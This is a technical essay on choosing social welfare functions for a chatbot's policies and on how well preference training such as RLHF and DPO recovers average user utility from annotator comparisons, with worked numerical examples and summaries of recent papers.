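Nash welfare takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that two people bargaining should choose the agreement with the highest product of gains, measured from what each would get without one. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the idea to whole societies in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). They added to the available options an "origin", a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, and argued that we should judge social welfare by how far each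 person has risen above it in relative terms. With conditions such as anonymity and a Pareto condition, they derived the rule of maximising

(u₁(x) − u₁(origin)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(origin)) × … × (uₙ(x) − uₙ(origin)).

Doubling one person's utilities doubles this product for every option, so the ranking stays the same. Moulin notes that Nash welfare is the only function whose ranking doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utilities. In the 90/10 example, multiplying the minority's utilities by 2, or one user's by 300, changes which policy has the highest average, but B has the highest Nash welfare in every case. A user who exaggerates how much everything matters to her therefore gains nothing, and a utility monster has no more influence than anyone else.

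This property is attractive if we can't compare people's units, but we have assumed that the developer can. If the minority users have twice as much at stake as she first thought, she may well want that to count, and Nash welfare leaves it out. It gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 the same value as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, because both double a person's utility.

Moulin's example of a shared radio shows how the functions divide time between groups. Each person in a room likes one of five stations and gets nothing from the others. A manager who maximises average utility plays the most popular station all the time. Under maximin he gives each station a fifth of the time, regardless of its number of fans, and under Nash welfare he gives each station time in proportion to that number. In a variant with five listeners, two like only one station each, while the other three each like two of the remaining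 three stations. If the manager maximises the average, the two picky listeners never hear their stations. Under maximin, everyone hears something they like 28.6% of the time. Under Nash welfare, all five stations get equal time, so the picky listeners hear something they like 20% of the time and the flexible ones 40%. Moulin prefers the Nash division because it rewards people for being easy to please.

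A chatbot could divide its replies in the same way. In the earlier example about grief, 60 users get 0.9 from a secular reply and 0.3 from a faith-affirming one, and 40 users get the reverse. A developer who maximises the average always gives the secular reply. If she applies maximin to people's expected utilities, she gives each reply half the time. Under Nash welfare, the share x of secular replies maximises

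0.6 × log(0.3 + 0.6x) + 0.4 × log(0.9 − 0.6x),

which gives x = 0.7. But if we measure each person's utility from the reply they like less, the utilities become 0.6 and 0, and the best share is 0.6, in proportion to the size of the groups. Nobody's preferences have changed, only the zero.

The choice of zero can also change which policy wins. If we add 1 to every minority user's utility in the 90/10 example, the geometric means become 0.92 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.71 for C, so Nash welfare selects A instead of B. The averages become 0.92, 0.88 and 0.75, so A stays ahead. According to Moulin, requiring that the ranking of policies not depend on individual zeros singles out the average, just as requiring that it not depend on individual scales singles out Nash welfare.

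People can exploit the choice of zero. Suppose the majority users insist that a utility of 0.4 is no better than nothing, and the developer accepts this. Measured from 0.4, their utilities are 0.5 under A and 0.4 under B. They now lose a fifth of their utility by switching from A to B, instead of a ninth, which is enough to make A the best policy again. Any zero for the majority above about 0.35 has this effect.

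*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on choices in two-player games, fixes the zero by convention. It measures each player's utility from the lowest payoff that player could get in the game. If we did this in the 90/10 example, A and C would both have zero Nash welfare, because A is the minority's worst policy and C is the majority's, so B would win. Suppose we then add a policy E, which nobody intends to use, that gives majority users 0.65 and minority users −1. The minority's zero drops to −1, so their utility under A rises from 0 to 1.1, and A now has the highest Nash welfare. Adding a policy that is much worse for the ten minority users has replaced B with A, which they like less.

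*GTAlign* (2025), a method for training language models with ideas from game theory, uses the geometric mean as a training objective. Its score is √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is a welfare score for the model. One reason it gives is that the score should be zero whenever either side gets nothing. But every function in the family with ε of 1 or more also meets this condition when written as a mean. *GTAlign* also requires the score to rise whenever one side gains and the other doesn't lose, but the score can't rise while the other side stays at zero. This would be a serious problem in a large population, because one user with zero utility under every policy would make all policies tie, whatever they did for everyone else.

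Nash welfare also doesn't reliably protect very small groups. It favours B over A when the minority makes up more than 6.2% of users, compared with 16.7% for the average, so a minority of 3% still loses. Suppose that tables lower the utility of the 1% of users who rely on screen readers from 0.9 to 0.2 and raise everyone else's from 0.50 to 0.52. The gain for the 99% raises the average logarithm of utility by 0.039 and the loss for the 1% lowers it by 0.015, so Nash welfare selects tables too. The developer would need an ε above about 3.4 to choose plain sentences.

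### The worst-off user

Maximin protects the screen-reader users however few they are, because it disregards how many people gain or lose. This is also the usual objection to it. If policy C had one minority user instead of ten, and 90 million majority users, maximin would still lower each majority user's utility by 0.15 to raise one person's from 0.6 to 0.65.

A single user who gets almost nothing from any policy can also control maximin's choice, much as the utility monster controls the average by caring enormously. Suppose we add someone who gets 0.03 under A, 0.02 under B and 0.01 under C. Maximin now selects A, and the original ten minority users get 0.1 again. Moulin notes that people have a reason to understate their utilities under an egalitarian rule and to overstate them if the developer maximises the sum.

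Maximin also violates the strong Pareto condition. A new policy that gave minority users the same 0.65 as C, but majority users 0.9, would make 90 people better off and nobody worse off. The lowest utility is 0.65 under both policies, so maximin ranks them equally. Leximin ranks the new policy above C, and it still selects C over A and B. Moulin shows that the family approaches leximin, not plain maximin, as ε grows.

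A drawback of leximin is that it is discontinuous. If policy B gave minority users 0.65 instead of 0.6, leximin would select B, because the worst-off users would do equally well under B and C and the majority would do better under B. If B gave the minority 0.6499, leximin would select C, and each of the 90 majority users would lose 0.15 because of a difference too small for anyone to notice.

Moulin thinks different decisions call for different welfare functions. Suppose a town spread along a road has to decide where to put a public facility, and each resident wants it close to home. Minimising the total distance puts it at the median resident's home, while minimising the longest distance puts it halfway between the two people who live furthest apart. He finds the median more appealing for a swimming pool, because people who live far from town chose to do so, and the midpoint more appealing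 for a police station, because everyone needs the police. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, he thinks nobody would hesitate to pick the one carrying the most people.

By this reasoning, a developer might maximise average utility for tone and formatting but give more weight to the worst-off users when people ask about emergencies. She would have to classify requests as tastes or needs, though, and as the screen-reader example shows, a need can easily look like a preference about layout.

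### Ranks, medians and floors

Another way to favour the worse off is to list utilities from lowest to highest and give each place on the list a smaller weight than the one before. The version in the table gives the lowest of the 100 utilities a weight of 199, the next 197, and so on down to 1. The ten minority users, who are worst off under A and B, then have 19% of the total weight instead of 10%. A scores 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.748 and B scores 0.762.

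These functions satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle and continuity. They also don't depend on a common zero, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility raises every score equally. But they violate separability, so the ranking of two policies can depend on how well off someone is even if the choice doesn't affect them. Suppose three people have weights of 3, 2 and 1 from the worst off up. One policy gives Ann 0.3 and Bob 0.9, and another gives Ann 0.5 and Bob 0.55. If Carol gets 0.1 under both policies, the second is better, 1.85 to 1.80. If she gets 1 under both, the first is better, 3.7 to 3.6. For a chatbot with millions of users, the right way to treat two groups could depend on an upgrade for a third. An egalitarian may not mind, since how unequal a society is depends on everyone in it.

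*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists a related formula in which the i-th utility has weight αⁱ. The paper calls this a leximin function, but if people are ordered from worst off to best off and α is a fixed number below 1, the formula only approximates leximin. With α = 0.9, the ten worst-off people have 65% of the weight and B wins. With α = 0.8, they have 89% and C wins.

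Median utility depends only on the person in the middle. A model that maximised it would choose A in the 90/10 example, even if A gave minority users nothing. Its advantage is that extreme utilities have no effect, so one user with a measured utility of 300 can't distort the result. But a developer who maximised the median would have no reason to make an improvement that reached only the worst-served 49% of users. The median therefore violates the strong Pareto condition and is worse for outnumbered people than the average.

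A developer could instead maximise average utility among policies that give everyone at least some minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues' limits on harm work similarly. A minimum of 0.5 excludes A, so the rule selects B. A minimum of 0.62 also excludes B, so the rule selects C. A minimum of 0.7 excludes all three, leaving no policy to select.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more complete version, called sufficientism. It first caps each person's utility at the threshold and adds up the results, giving priority to the worse off. If policies tie, it raises any utility below the threshold to the threshold and compares the sums. With a threshold of 0.7 and a logarithmic transformation at the first step, B wins again, because 90 users reach the threshold under B and none do under C. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.62 changes the choice from B to C, and raising it to 0.7 changes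 the choice back to B.

A threshold is appealing because there may be some level of service that everyone is entitled to, and above which inequality is harmless. The usual objection is that no level seems important enough to justify giving so much priority to users below it. If one user is slightly below the threshold, lifting her to it takes precedence over any benefit to a million users who are already above it. A threshold also gives no reason to help someone just above it rather than someone far better off.

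### Before or after the coin lands

A policy gives each user a probability of getting each reply, so the developer has to decide when to apply the welfare function. She can work out each person's expected utility and then apply the function to those numbers, which economists call the ex ante approach. Or she can apply the function to each possible final outcome and then take the expected value, which is the ex post approach. Both approaches use the same probabilities for everyone here, so differences in people's beliefs can't explain any disagreement between them. The order makes no difference for the average, but it can change the decision for functions that favour the worse off.

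Suppose a chatbot has two users. A safe policy gives each of them a utility of 0.48. A risky policy tosses a fair coin to decide which user gets 0.9 and which gets 0.1.

| | First user | Second user | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Risky policy, heads | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Risky policy, tails | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each user has an expected utility of 0.5 under the risky policy, so both prefer it. A developer who applies Nash welfare to final outcomes rejects it, because the geometric mean of the users' utilities will be 0.3 whichever way the coin lands. She overrules a unanimous preference, even though the users agree about the probabilities and nobody is mistaken. If she applies Nash welfare to expected utilities instead, she chooses the risky policy, because it scores 0.5 and the alternative scores 0.48. But she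 then knows in advance that the policy will produce an outcome she considers worse than the one she turned down.

Harsanyi's theorem shows that only a weighted sum of people's utilities satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and always respects the preferences they all share. Any other welfare function has to give up one of these properties. The ex post approach keeps the axioms and gives up the Pareto condition for lotteries, and the ex ante approach does the reverse. This is probably the best argument for the average over the other functions in this section.

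Adler takes the ex post side. According to Voorhoeve's (2013) review, the core idea of Adler's *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* is that large public policies should maximise the expected sum of transformed utilities. Prioritarians who agree can point out that someone is certain to end up at 0.1, and that both users' willingness to take the risk doesn't make that person better off.

The reply is harder to defend when only one person is involved. Suppose a single user can have a utility of 0.48 for certain or an even chance of 0.9 and 0.1. An ex post prioritarian with ε = 1 gives her the 0.48, even though the gamble has a higher expected utility. Nobody else is affected, so it is unclear what could justify overriding her interests. David McCarthy observes in *The Priority View* that early discussions of the view mostly left out risk and assumed that the view could be understood without it.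 He defends the principle that it matters more to benefit people who are worse off, but concludes that the priority view fails on ethical and conceptual grounds.

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant takes the ex ante side and gives up the independence axiom. In *Geometric Rationality Is Not VNM Rational*, he describes a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob more strongly prefers Boston, so they would move to Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would love and Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob already gains so much from the chance of moving to California.

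To reproduce this with numbers, suppose Alice gets a utility of 0.6 from Atlanta and 0.3 from Boston or California, while Bob gets 0.2 from Atlanta, 0.6 from Boston and 1 from California. The product of their utilities is 0.12 for Atlanta and 0.18 for Boston. If there is an 80% chance they will go to California, the plan with Atlanta as the fallback gives Alice an expected 0.36 and Bob 0.84, a product of 0.30. The plan with Boston as the fallback gives them 0.30 and 0.92, a product of 0.28. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their order, which violates independence. A couple who maximised the sum would choose Boston with or without the chance of California.

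Suppose Bob hears that he didn't get the job, and someone offers to let the couple switch to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant argues that they don't want to switch, because they agreed to a fair plan and are keeping to it, and their idea of fairness takes into account what would have happened if Bob had been hired. This is a reply to the possible objection that such a couple would lose money, since they would seem to have a reason to accept the offer.

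A utilitarian can object that Bob never lives in California, so he gives up Boston to balance a benefit he didn't receive, and that Alice gains less from Atlanta than he loses. The couple could avoid violating independence by counting "Atlanta after Bob had his chance" as a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", as in Broome's reply to Diamond. Utilitarians can also accept a geometric rule as a sensible procedure for two people who have to live together, without accepting that it measures which outcome is better.

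Another argument for the geometric rule is that we can rescale people's utilities so that the average and maximin both select the policy with the highest Nash welfare. This applies when the developer can mix policies freely and uses expected utilities. In the 90/10 example, the mixture with the highest Nash welfare uses A 28% of the time and B the rest, which gives majority users an expected 0.828 and minority users 0.46. If we rescale each person's utilities so that this mixture is worth exactly 1 to everyone, A and B both have an average of 1 and C has 0.85, so no policy has a higher average than the mixture. Maximin selects the mixture too, because every other policy leaves someone below 1. Such a scale always exists if everyone can get more than zero, and someone undecided between the average and maximin might see this agreement as a reason to choose Nash welfare. But we chose the scale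 to produce the agreement. On the original scale, which we assumed was the right one, the average still selects A and maximin still selects C.

If the developer instead applied Nash welfare to final outcomes, the score of a mixture would lie between the scores of A and B, so she would use B all the time. A floor has a similar ambiguity. If everyone must have an expected utility of at least 0.5, she can use A for a fifth of conversations and B for the rest, which raises the average from 0.78 to 0.788. If every conversation has to meet the floor, she can't use A at all.

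As with Diamond's coin, the choice between the two approaches matters less for people who use the chatbot often. It matters most for someone who asks a single urgent question about an overdose, because if the reply she gets is wrong, having had a good chance of a better one doesn't help her.

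## What do people's choices reveal about the average?

A developer who wants to maximise average utility must infer it from people's choices, usually without a record of who made each one. This can be impossible, however many choices she collects.

Suppose annotators compare two replies, with utility scaled so that the choice precision β is 1. One annotator in ten prefers the first reply by 4 units, and the other nine prefer the second by 0.215. In the Bradley–Terry model, the one picks the first reply 98.2% of the time and the other nine each pick it 44.6% of the time. Together they split evenly, since 0.1 × 0.982 + 0.9 × 0.446 is 0.50. The developer would see the same split if nobody cared which reply they got. But the first reply has the higher average utility, by 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 0.215 = 0.21. If we reverse everyone's preferences, the split stays at 50/50, but the second reply has the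 higher average utility by 0.21.

The cause is the curve that links utility to choice, which flattens as the utility difference grows. When a person's utility difference grows from 0 to 4, the chance that they pick the better reply rises from 50% to 98.2%. When it grows from 4 to 8, the chance rises by less than two percentage points, although those four units count fully towards the average. If the chance rose in a straight line, the share of annotators who picked the first reply would be 50% plus a fixed multiple of the average difference, and the developer could calculate the average difference from that share. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues explain that if the curve has any other shape, two populations can make the same choices and have different averages, even for a single prompt with two responses.

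Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 doesn't solve this. In the 90/10 example, the majority prefers policy A to B by 0.1 and the minority prefers B by 0.5. If β = 5 and annotators compare typical replies from the two policies, A's reply wins 56.8% of the time. It would also win 56.8% of the time if the majority preferred it by 0.107 and the minority preferred B's by 1, the most the scale allows. But A has the higher average utility in the first case, and B has the higher average in the second.

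Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a stronger result for utilities without such a limit. Suppose everyone prefers the first reply by 0.2, so that it wins 55% of comparisons. If instead 1% of people prefer it by 20 and the rest are indifferent, the average difference is still 0.2, but the first reply wins only 50.5% of comparisons. If 0.1% prefer it by 200, it wins 50.05%. However much data the developer plans to collect, some population with the same average makes choices too close to coin tosses for her to tell which reply is better, so no algorithm can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof works for any continuous link between utility and choice.

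### An argument for the average from missing information

Shirali and colleagues still think a developer should aim for the average if she has to give everyone the same policy. She may have to because she can't tell what kind of user she is serving, or because she wants everyone to get the same answer on questions of fact or safety. They divide people into types whose members share the same utilities, and ask which ways of combining the types' utilities make sense given what can be learned from people's choices.

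Even if we knew exactly how often each type picks each response, we wouldn't know where the zero of its utility scale lies. Shirali and colleagues therefore require a welfare function to rank responses the same way whatever constant we add to each type's utilities. The comparison between two responses can then depend only on how much each type gains or loses, and if the function is also continuous, it must be a weighted sum. d'Aspremont and Gevers derived the sum from similar assumptions. Maximin and Nash welfare are ruled out because their rankings depend on where each zero lies. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because they think unequal ones would need a strong justification.

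This argument shows which welfare functions a developer can apply using comparisons alone, not which one is fair. Someone who thinks the worst-off users deserve priority can reply that the developer should find out who they are. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of welfare function is ultimately a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Their requirement also assumes that we know how each type chooses. If the data are anonymous, the average fails the requirement too, because different utilities that fit the pooled choices can rank two replies in opposite orders.

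Standard training doesn't aim for the average. Given enough data, DPO ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to another randomly drawn response. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally common types of reader. The first type gets a utility of 4 from a long summary, 1 from a medium one and 0 from a short one. The second gets 0 from the long summary, 1 from the medium one and 4 from the short one. The third gets 1 from the medium summary and 0 from the others. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium summaries, but medium summaries have a slightly higher Borda score.

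The Borda score also depends on which rivals the developer includes. Shirali and colleagues fitted utilities to the answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions, treating the answer options as rival responses. For 306 of the questions, they could change the Borda ranking by changing how often each option appeared in comparisons, and for 136 they could change which option came first. Average utility doesn't depend on which options are compared or how often. These utilities are only a stand-in for the utilities of chatbot replies, though, since choosing "not at all likely" in a survey about electric cars isn't like receiving a reply from a chatbot.

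### When every type judges every pair

Now suppose the developer knows the types, they are equally common, and one member of each type judges every pair of responses. This is far more information than most datasets contain. Shirali and colleagues show that she can then train a policy directly on the comparisons and reach the policy with the highest average utility, after the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. But she has to discard every pair on which the types disagree.

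Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a person's utility difference between two responses is g, the odds that they pick the first are e^g to 1. For two people with differences g₁ and g₂, the probabilities multiply, so the odds that both pick the first response rather than both picking the second are e^(g₁+g₂) to 1. The choices on unanimous pairs therefore depend on the sum of the differences, which the logistic curve no longer distorts.

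Suppose the opening example has ten types. One prefers the first reply by 4, and the other nine prefer the second by 0.215. These differences sum to 2.065 in favor of the first reply, so when all ten types agree, they pick it about eight times as often as the second. The developer gets the right answer, but all ten agree on fewer than one pair in a thousand.

A developer who trains the policy directly, without a reward model, as in DPO, can't avoid this waste by designing a better objective. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any such objective that reaches the right answer with enough data must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Consistency therefore conflicts with sample efficiency. The result holds only if the objective depends on the responses through the policy and the reference model. The developer can use all the comparisons by training a reward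 model for each type, averaging their scores, and relabeling the data with the averages, but this requires training and storing several models.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B for three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on pooled labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The experiment leaves out the method's main drawback, the loss of pairs on which users disagree, because the researchers asked the simulated users about each pair repeatedly until they agreed.

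### More than one answer from each person

A developer who can't identify types may still be able to record which answers came from the same person. The table shows how much this would help if each annotator judged the same two replies several times, making a fresh choice each time.

| Population | Picks the first reply once | Twice out of two | Three times out of three | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
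| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 10% prefer the first by 4, 90% the second by 0.215 | 50% | 27.6% | 17.5% | 0.21 for the first |
| The same with preferences reversed | 50% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 0.21 for the second |

We can tell that people differ from two answers per person, but we need the third to tell which reply has the higher average utility. Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO that uses two answers per person to estimate how much utility differences vary between people, then adjusts for the effect of that variation on pooled choices. In a small simulation, the correction moved DPO towards the responses with the highest average utility. It can't help in the example above, because both unequal populations have the same variation and 50/50 split.

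Real annotators would also remember their first answer and repeat it, so it makes more sense to ask them about different pairs. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough if utilities are linear, meaning that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's measurable features. They cite Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), who show this for Bradley–Terry choices, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), who show it for annotators who always pick the response they prefer. An indifferent population can look the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences if each person makes only one comparison, but two comparisons each let a developer work out the full distribution of preferences under some further conditions.

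For example, an annotator might choose between a religious and a secular reply about grief, then make the same choice about marriage. If people are indifferent, their two answers will match half the time. If half the population strongly prefers religious replies and half strongly prefers secular ones, the answers will nearly always match. The assumption of linear utilities connects the two questions by giving the religious content of a reply the same weight in both. The model can represent someone who wants religious replies about grief but not about marriage only if it has separate features for the two topics.

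Halpern and colleagues say that a developer who knows the distribution of preferences can maximise any welfare function, including egalitarian ones. This seems to contradict Shirali and colleagues, who rule out maximin and Nash welfare because choices don't reveal the zero point of anyone's utility scale. The linear model sets the zero point by assuming that a response whose features are all zero gives everybody a utility of zero, which no comparison can test. If annotators never make mistakes, as Ge and colleagues assume, their choices don't reveal the scale's units either.

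Another option is to ask annotators to pick the best of three responses. Suppose half of them rank a secular reply first, a balanced one second and a faith-affirming one last, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every two-way comparison splits 50/50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when annotators see all three replies, nobody picks the balanced one, whereas indifferent annotators would pick it a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) found that best-of-three questions reveal nearly everything about the distribution of preferences in their model, again under structural assumptions.

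A full ranking of three responses contains three comparisons by the same person, so the two approaches overlap. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) describes Chidambaram and colleagues' contribution as comparing binary choices with three-way or ranked feedback. It also raises the more basic problem that some annotators may have no preference but must pick a response anyway. An even split can therefore reflect lasting differences between people, hidden indifference, or both.

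If the developer has only anonymous choices, she can try to infer hidden types while training a policy for each. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a possible way to combine serving diverse users with training policies directly. But Shirali and colleagues point out that the version they discuss has no guarantees, and that identifying the types requires extra assumptions.

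### Assuming symmetry

Aouad and colleagues avoid collecting extra data by assuming that preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. Under this assumption, for every person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount.

Under this assumption, the reply that wins most of the pooled comparisons has the higher average utility. If two replies have equal averages, each person who prefers the first by some amount has a counterpart who prefers the second by the same amount. Their chances of picking the first reply add up to one, so the population splits 50/50. Raising everyone's utility for the first reply then raises its average and moves its share of choices above 50%. For example, if half of the annotators prefer the first reply by 1.2 and half prefer the second by 0.8, the first has the higher average by 0.2 and wins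 53.9% of the time.

Their method, the sign estimator, changes one step of reward modelling. A standard reward model is fitted to match how often annotators choose each response. The sign estimator instead finds the scores that correctly predict the most individual choices, regardless of how confident each prediction is. Matching frequencies distorts the average even when preferences are symmetric. In a simplified case with linear utilities, Aouad and colleagues show that the standard method averages people's preferences but gives less weight to people whose choices are more predictable, so those who care strongly count for less than they should.

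With linear utilities, the sign estimator finds the direction of the average preference, meaning the relative importance of each feature, but not its overall strength. Its error shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. The best earlier methods that were equally general had errors that shrank as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, they would need about a million times as much data to halve the error.

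Aouad and colleagues tested the method on their simulated people without requiring symmetry. The angle between the estimated and the true average preference was 41°, down from 63° with standard training. The estimate disagreed with the population average on 8% of comparisons, down from 12%. An error of 41° is still large, and the simulated people may not disagree the way real people do.

Economists often assume symmetry by modelling people's preferences with a bell curve. But this assumption excludes cases where a small group with strong preferences is opposed by a large group with weak ones. With only two replies to compare, the sign estimator picks the one that most choices favour. In the 90/10 example, it would pick A's reply over B's even if the minority's loss were large enough to give B's reply the higher average utility. The estimator therefore lacks the main advantage that average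 utility has over majority voting for people who are outnumbered.

### How long people take to choose

Response times also hint at how much people care. In the threshold model that Echenique and colleagues use, evidence reaches a person's threshold faster when the utility difference between the options is larger, so the person chooses more reliably and more quickly. Reliability levels off near 100%, but decisions keep getting faster, so response times can distinguish strong preferences from very strong ones.

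Their method gives each choice a score, positive for the first response and negative for the second, whose size depends on how long the choice took. If the threshold is 1, a choice that takes a quarter of a unit of time counts as 3, one that takes a full unit counts as about 0.16, and one that takes two units counts as 0.004. Echenique and colleagues derive these sizes so that a person's expected score exactly equals their utility difference, whatever that difference is. Because this removes the curve, the average score across annotators is an unbiased estimate of the average utility difference, even if each annotator answers only once.

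The developer also has to estimate the threshold. She can do this from people's fastest choices, because how rare these are depends mostly on how much evidence people need and hardly at all on their preferences. If there are many responses to compare, she then uses ordinary linear regression to relate the scores to the responses' features. Echenique and colleagues prove that with enough data this recovers the average preference if utilities are linear and everyone has the same threshold.

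The researchers tested their method on 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one after a delay of one day to one year. They first fitted preferences about money and delay for each person separately and averaged the results. Then they tried to recover the direction of that average from up to 5,000 anonymous choices. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, their method reached about 0.998, an error of about 3.6 degrees, while using choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, an error of about 6.5 degrees.

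This is a real improvement, but the problem was easy and the standard method already did well on it. There were only two features, and the target was itself an estimate based on people's choices. An annotator may also spend most of a minute reading a long chatbot reply before starting to decide. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a fixed reading time, but leave reading times that vary at random to future work. For long replies, they suggest adding a feature that captures how hard a comparison is.

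If people's thresholds differ, the method estimates the lowest one and applies it to everyone. This makes the preferences of more careful annotators look weaker than they are. A developer can't fix this with only one answer per person, but she could estimate separate thresholds for groups she can observe, such as people doing different tasks. She would first need to record response times, which standard preference datasets don't include.

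### Reasons to exaggerate

All of these methods assume that annotators answer honestly, but someone who wants to influence the model may do better by exaggerating. In the 90/10 example, honest majority annotators pick A's reply over B's only 62% of the time, because they barely care. If they always picked it, A's reply would win 91% of the pooled comparisons instead of 57%. Exaggeration helps people with the weakest preferences most. Minority annotators have less to gain from it, since they already pick B's reply 92% of the time.

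Methods that measure the strength of preferences can make the problem worse. When strength is inferred from response time, an annotator can raise her score by clicking faster, without lying about which reply she prefers. With a threshold of 1, clicking after a twentieth of a unit of time gives a score of 19, more than a hundred times the score for taking a full unit.

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy she likes better by misreporting her preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening et al., 2025) shows that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that a single dishonest annotator can pull the policy arbitrarily far from the one with the highest welfare. It also shows that with k annotators, any strategyproof method does k times worse than the best policy in the worst case.

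Their own method is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's preferences separately, combines the estimates with a median instead of an average, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. One extreme report can't move a median far, but a median also doesn't reflect how strong an honest minority's preferences are. In the 90/10 example, the median difference between A and B is the majority's 0.1 in favour of A, however much the other ten users would lose.

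## How close does preference training come to the best average?

Anonymous comparisons can't always identify the response with the highest average utility, but a developer who trains on them may still come close. How close depends on how the training combines annotators' conflicting preferences. In RLHF, fitting the reward model combines them by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

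Fix one prompt and suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons. She draws both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution μ, so μ(z) is how often response z appears. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of choices between y and z that favour y. The Borda score of y is its chance of beating a randomly drawn response:

Borda(y) = Σ μ(z) P(y ≻ z), summed over all responses z.

Suppose also that the reward model is unrestricted, so it can give each response any score r(y) regardless of the others. Fitting it means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raising r(y) slightly changes the log-likelihood in proportion to the gap between how often y actually wins and how often the model predicts it will win. At the best fit, this gap is zero for every response:

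Σ μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ μ(z) P(y ≻ z).

The right side is the Borda score of y. The left side is an increasing function of r(y), the same one for every response, so one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. They also explain that the rule favours a response that is fairly acceptable against many rivals, even if another response has stronger support in a direct comparison. Responses that some people love and others hate do badly. Critics of Borda's rule complain that it rewards blandness, and a chatbot trained this way could give inoffensive answers that few people would pick as their favourite.

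The rule is also sensitive to near-copies. In the example of three groups whose majority preferences run in a circle, secular beats balanced, balanced beats faith-affirming, and faith-affirming beats secular. If annotators always pick the reply they prefer, each of these contests ends 67% to 33%, and all three replies have a Borda score of 50%. Adding ten rewordings of the faith-affirming reply and drawing all 13 replies equally often changes the scores, even though nobody's opinion has changed. The balanced reply rises to 63% because it beats every rewording, while the secular reply falls to 37% because it loses to every one. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, but someone has to define "close".

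In practice, a reward model can't score each response independently, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a model restricted in this way can score one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first. Many developers also reduce the annotators' choices on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the model. The reward model then follows a different rule, named after Arthur Copeland, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. Using only the verdicts discards the size of each majority, which is the only indication of how strongly people feel.

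### The best possible guarantee

Gölz and colleagues use a measure they call distortion to describe how far a method can fall short of the best average utility. For a given population, they divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population, given unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the policy's average utility is always at least half of the best achievable average. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same choice precision β.

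Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.53 when β = 5.

The proof uses a population in which a small group cares a great deal about one response and everyone else cares slightly about the others. Suppose a chatbot can give 100 different responses. Just under 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from the 99 ordinary ones. The other 80% or so get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each ordinary one. With β = 5, the minority picks the special response over any ordinary one 99.3% of the time, and the majority does so 37.8% of the time. Across all users, the special response therefore wins half of its comparisons. Both groups are indifferent between any two ordinary responses, so those comparisons also split evenly.

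Users are therefore equally likely to prefer either response in any pair, so the data don't reveal which response is special. Any policy a method produces must give some response a probability of at most 1%, and that response could be the special one. Users would then get an average utility of about 0.08, whereas always giving the special response would yield 0.2. The ratio is about 2.45, and it approaches 2.53 as the number of responses grows and the majority's utility shrinks.

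The number 2.53 comes from the shape of the choice curve. The majority's preferences are weak, so they fall where the curve is steepest, and the share of choices changes at a rate of about 1.25 per unit of utility. The minority's preferences span the whole range, over which the average rate is only 0.493. A unit of the majority's utility therefore has about 2.53 times as much influence on the data as a unit of the minority's.

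The ratio can be high even when the loss is small. As the majority's utility shrinks towards zero, the minority needed to balance it shrinks too, so both averages approach zero, and so does the difference between them. In populations of this kind, the largest absolute loss at β = 5 is about 0.21, at a ratio of only about 2.

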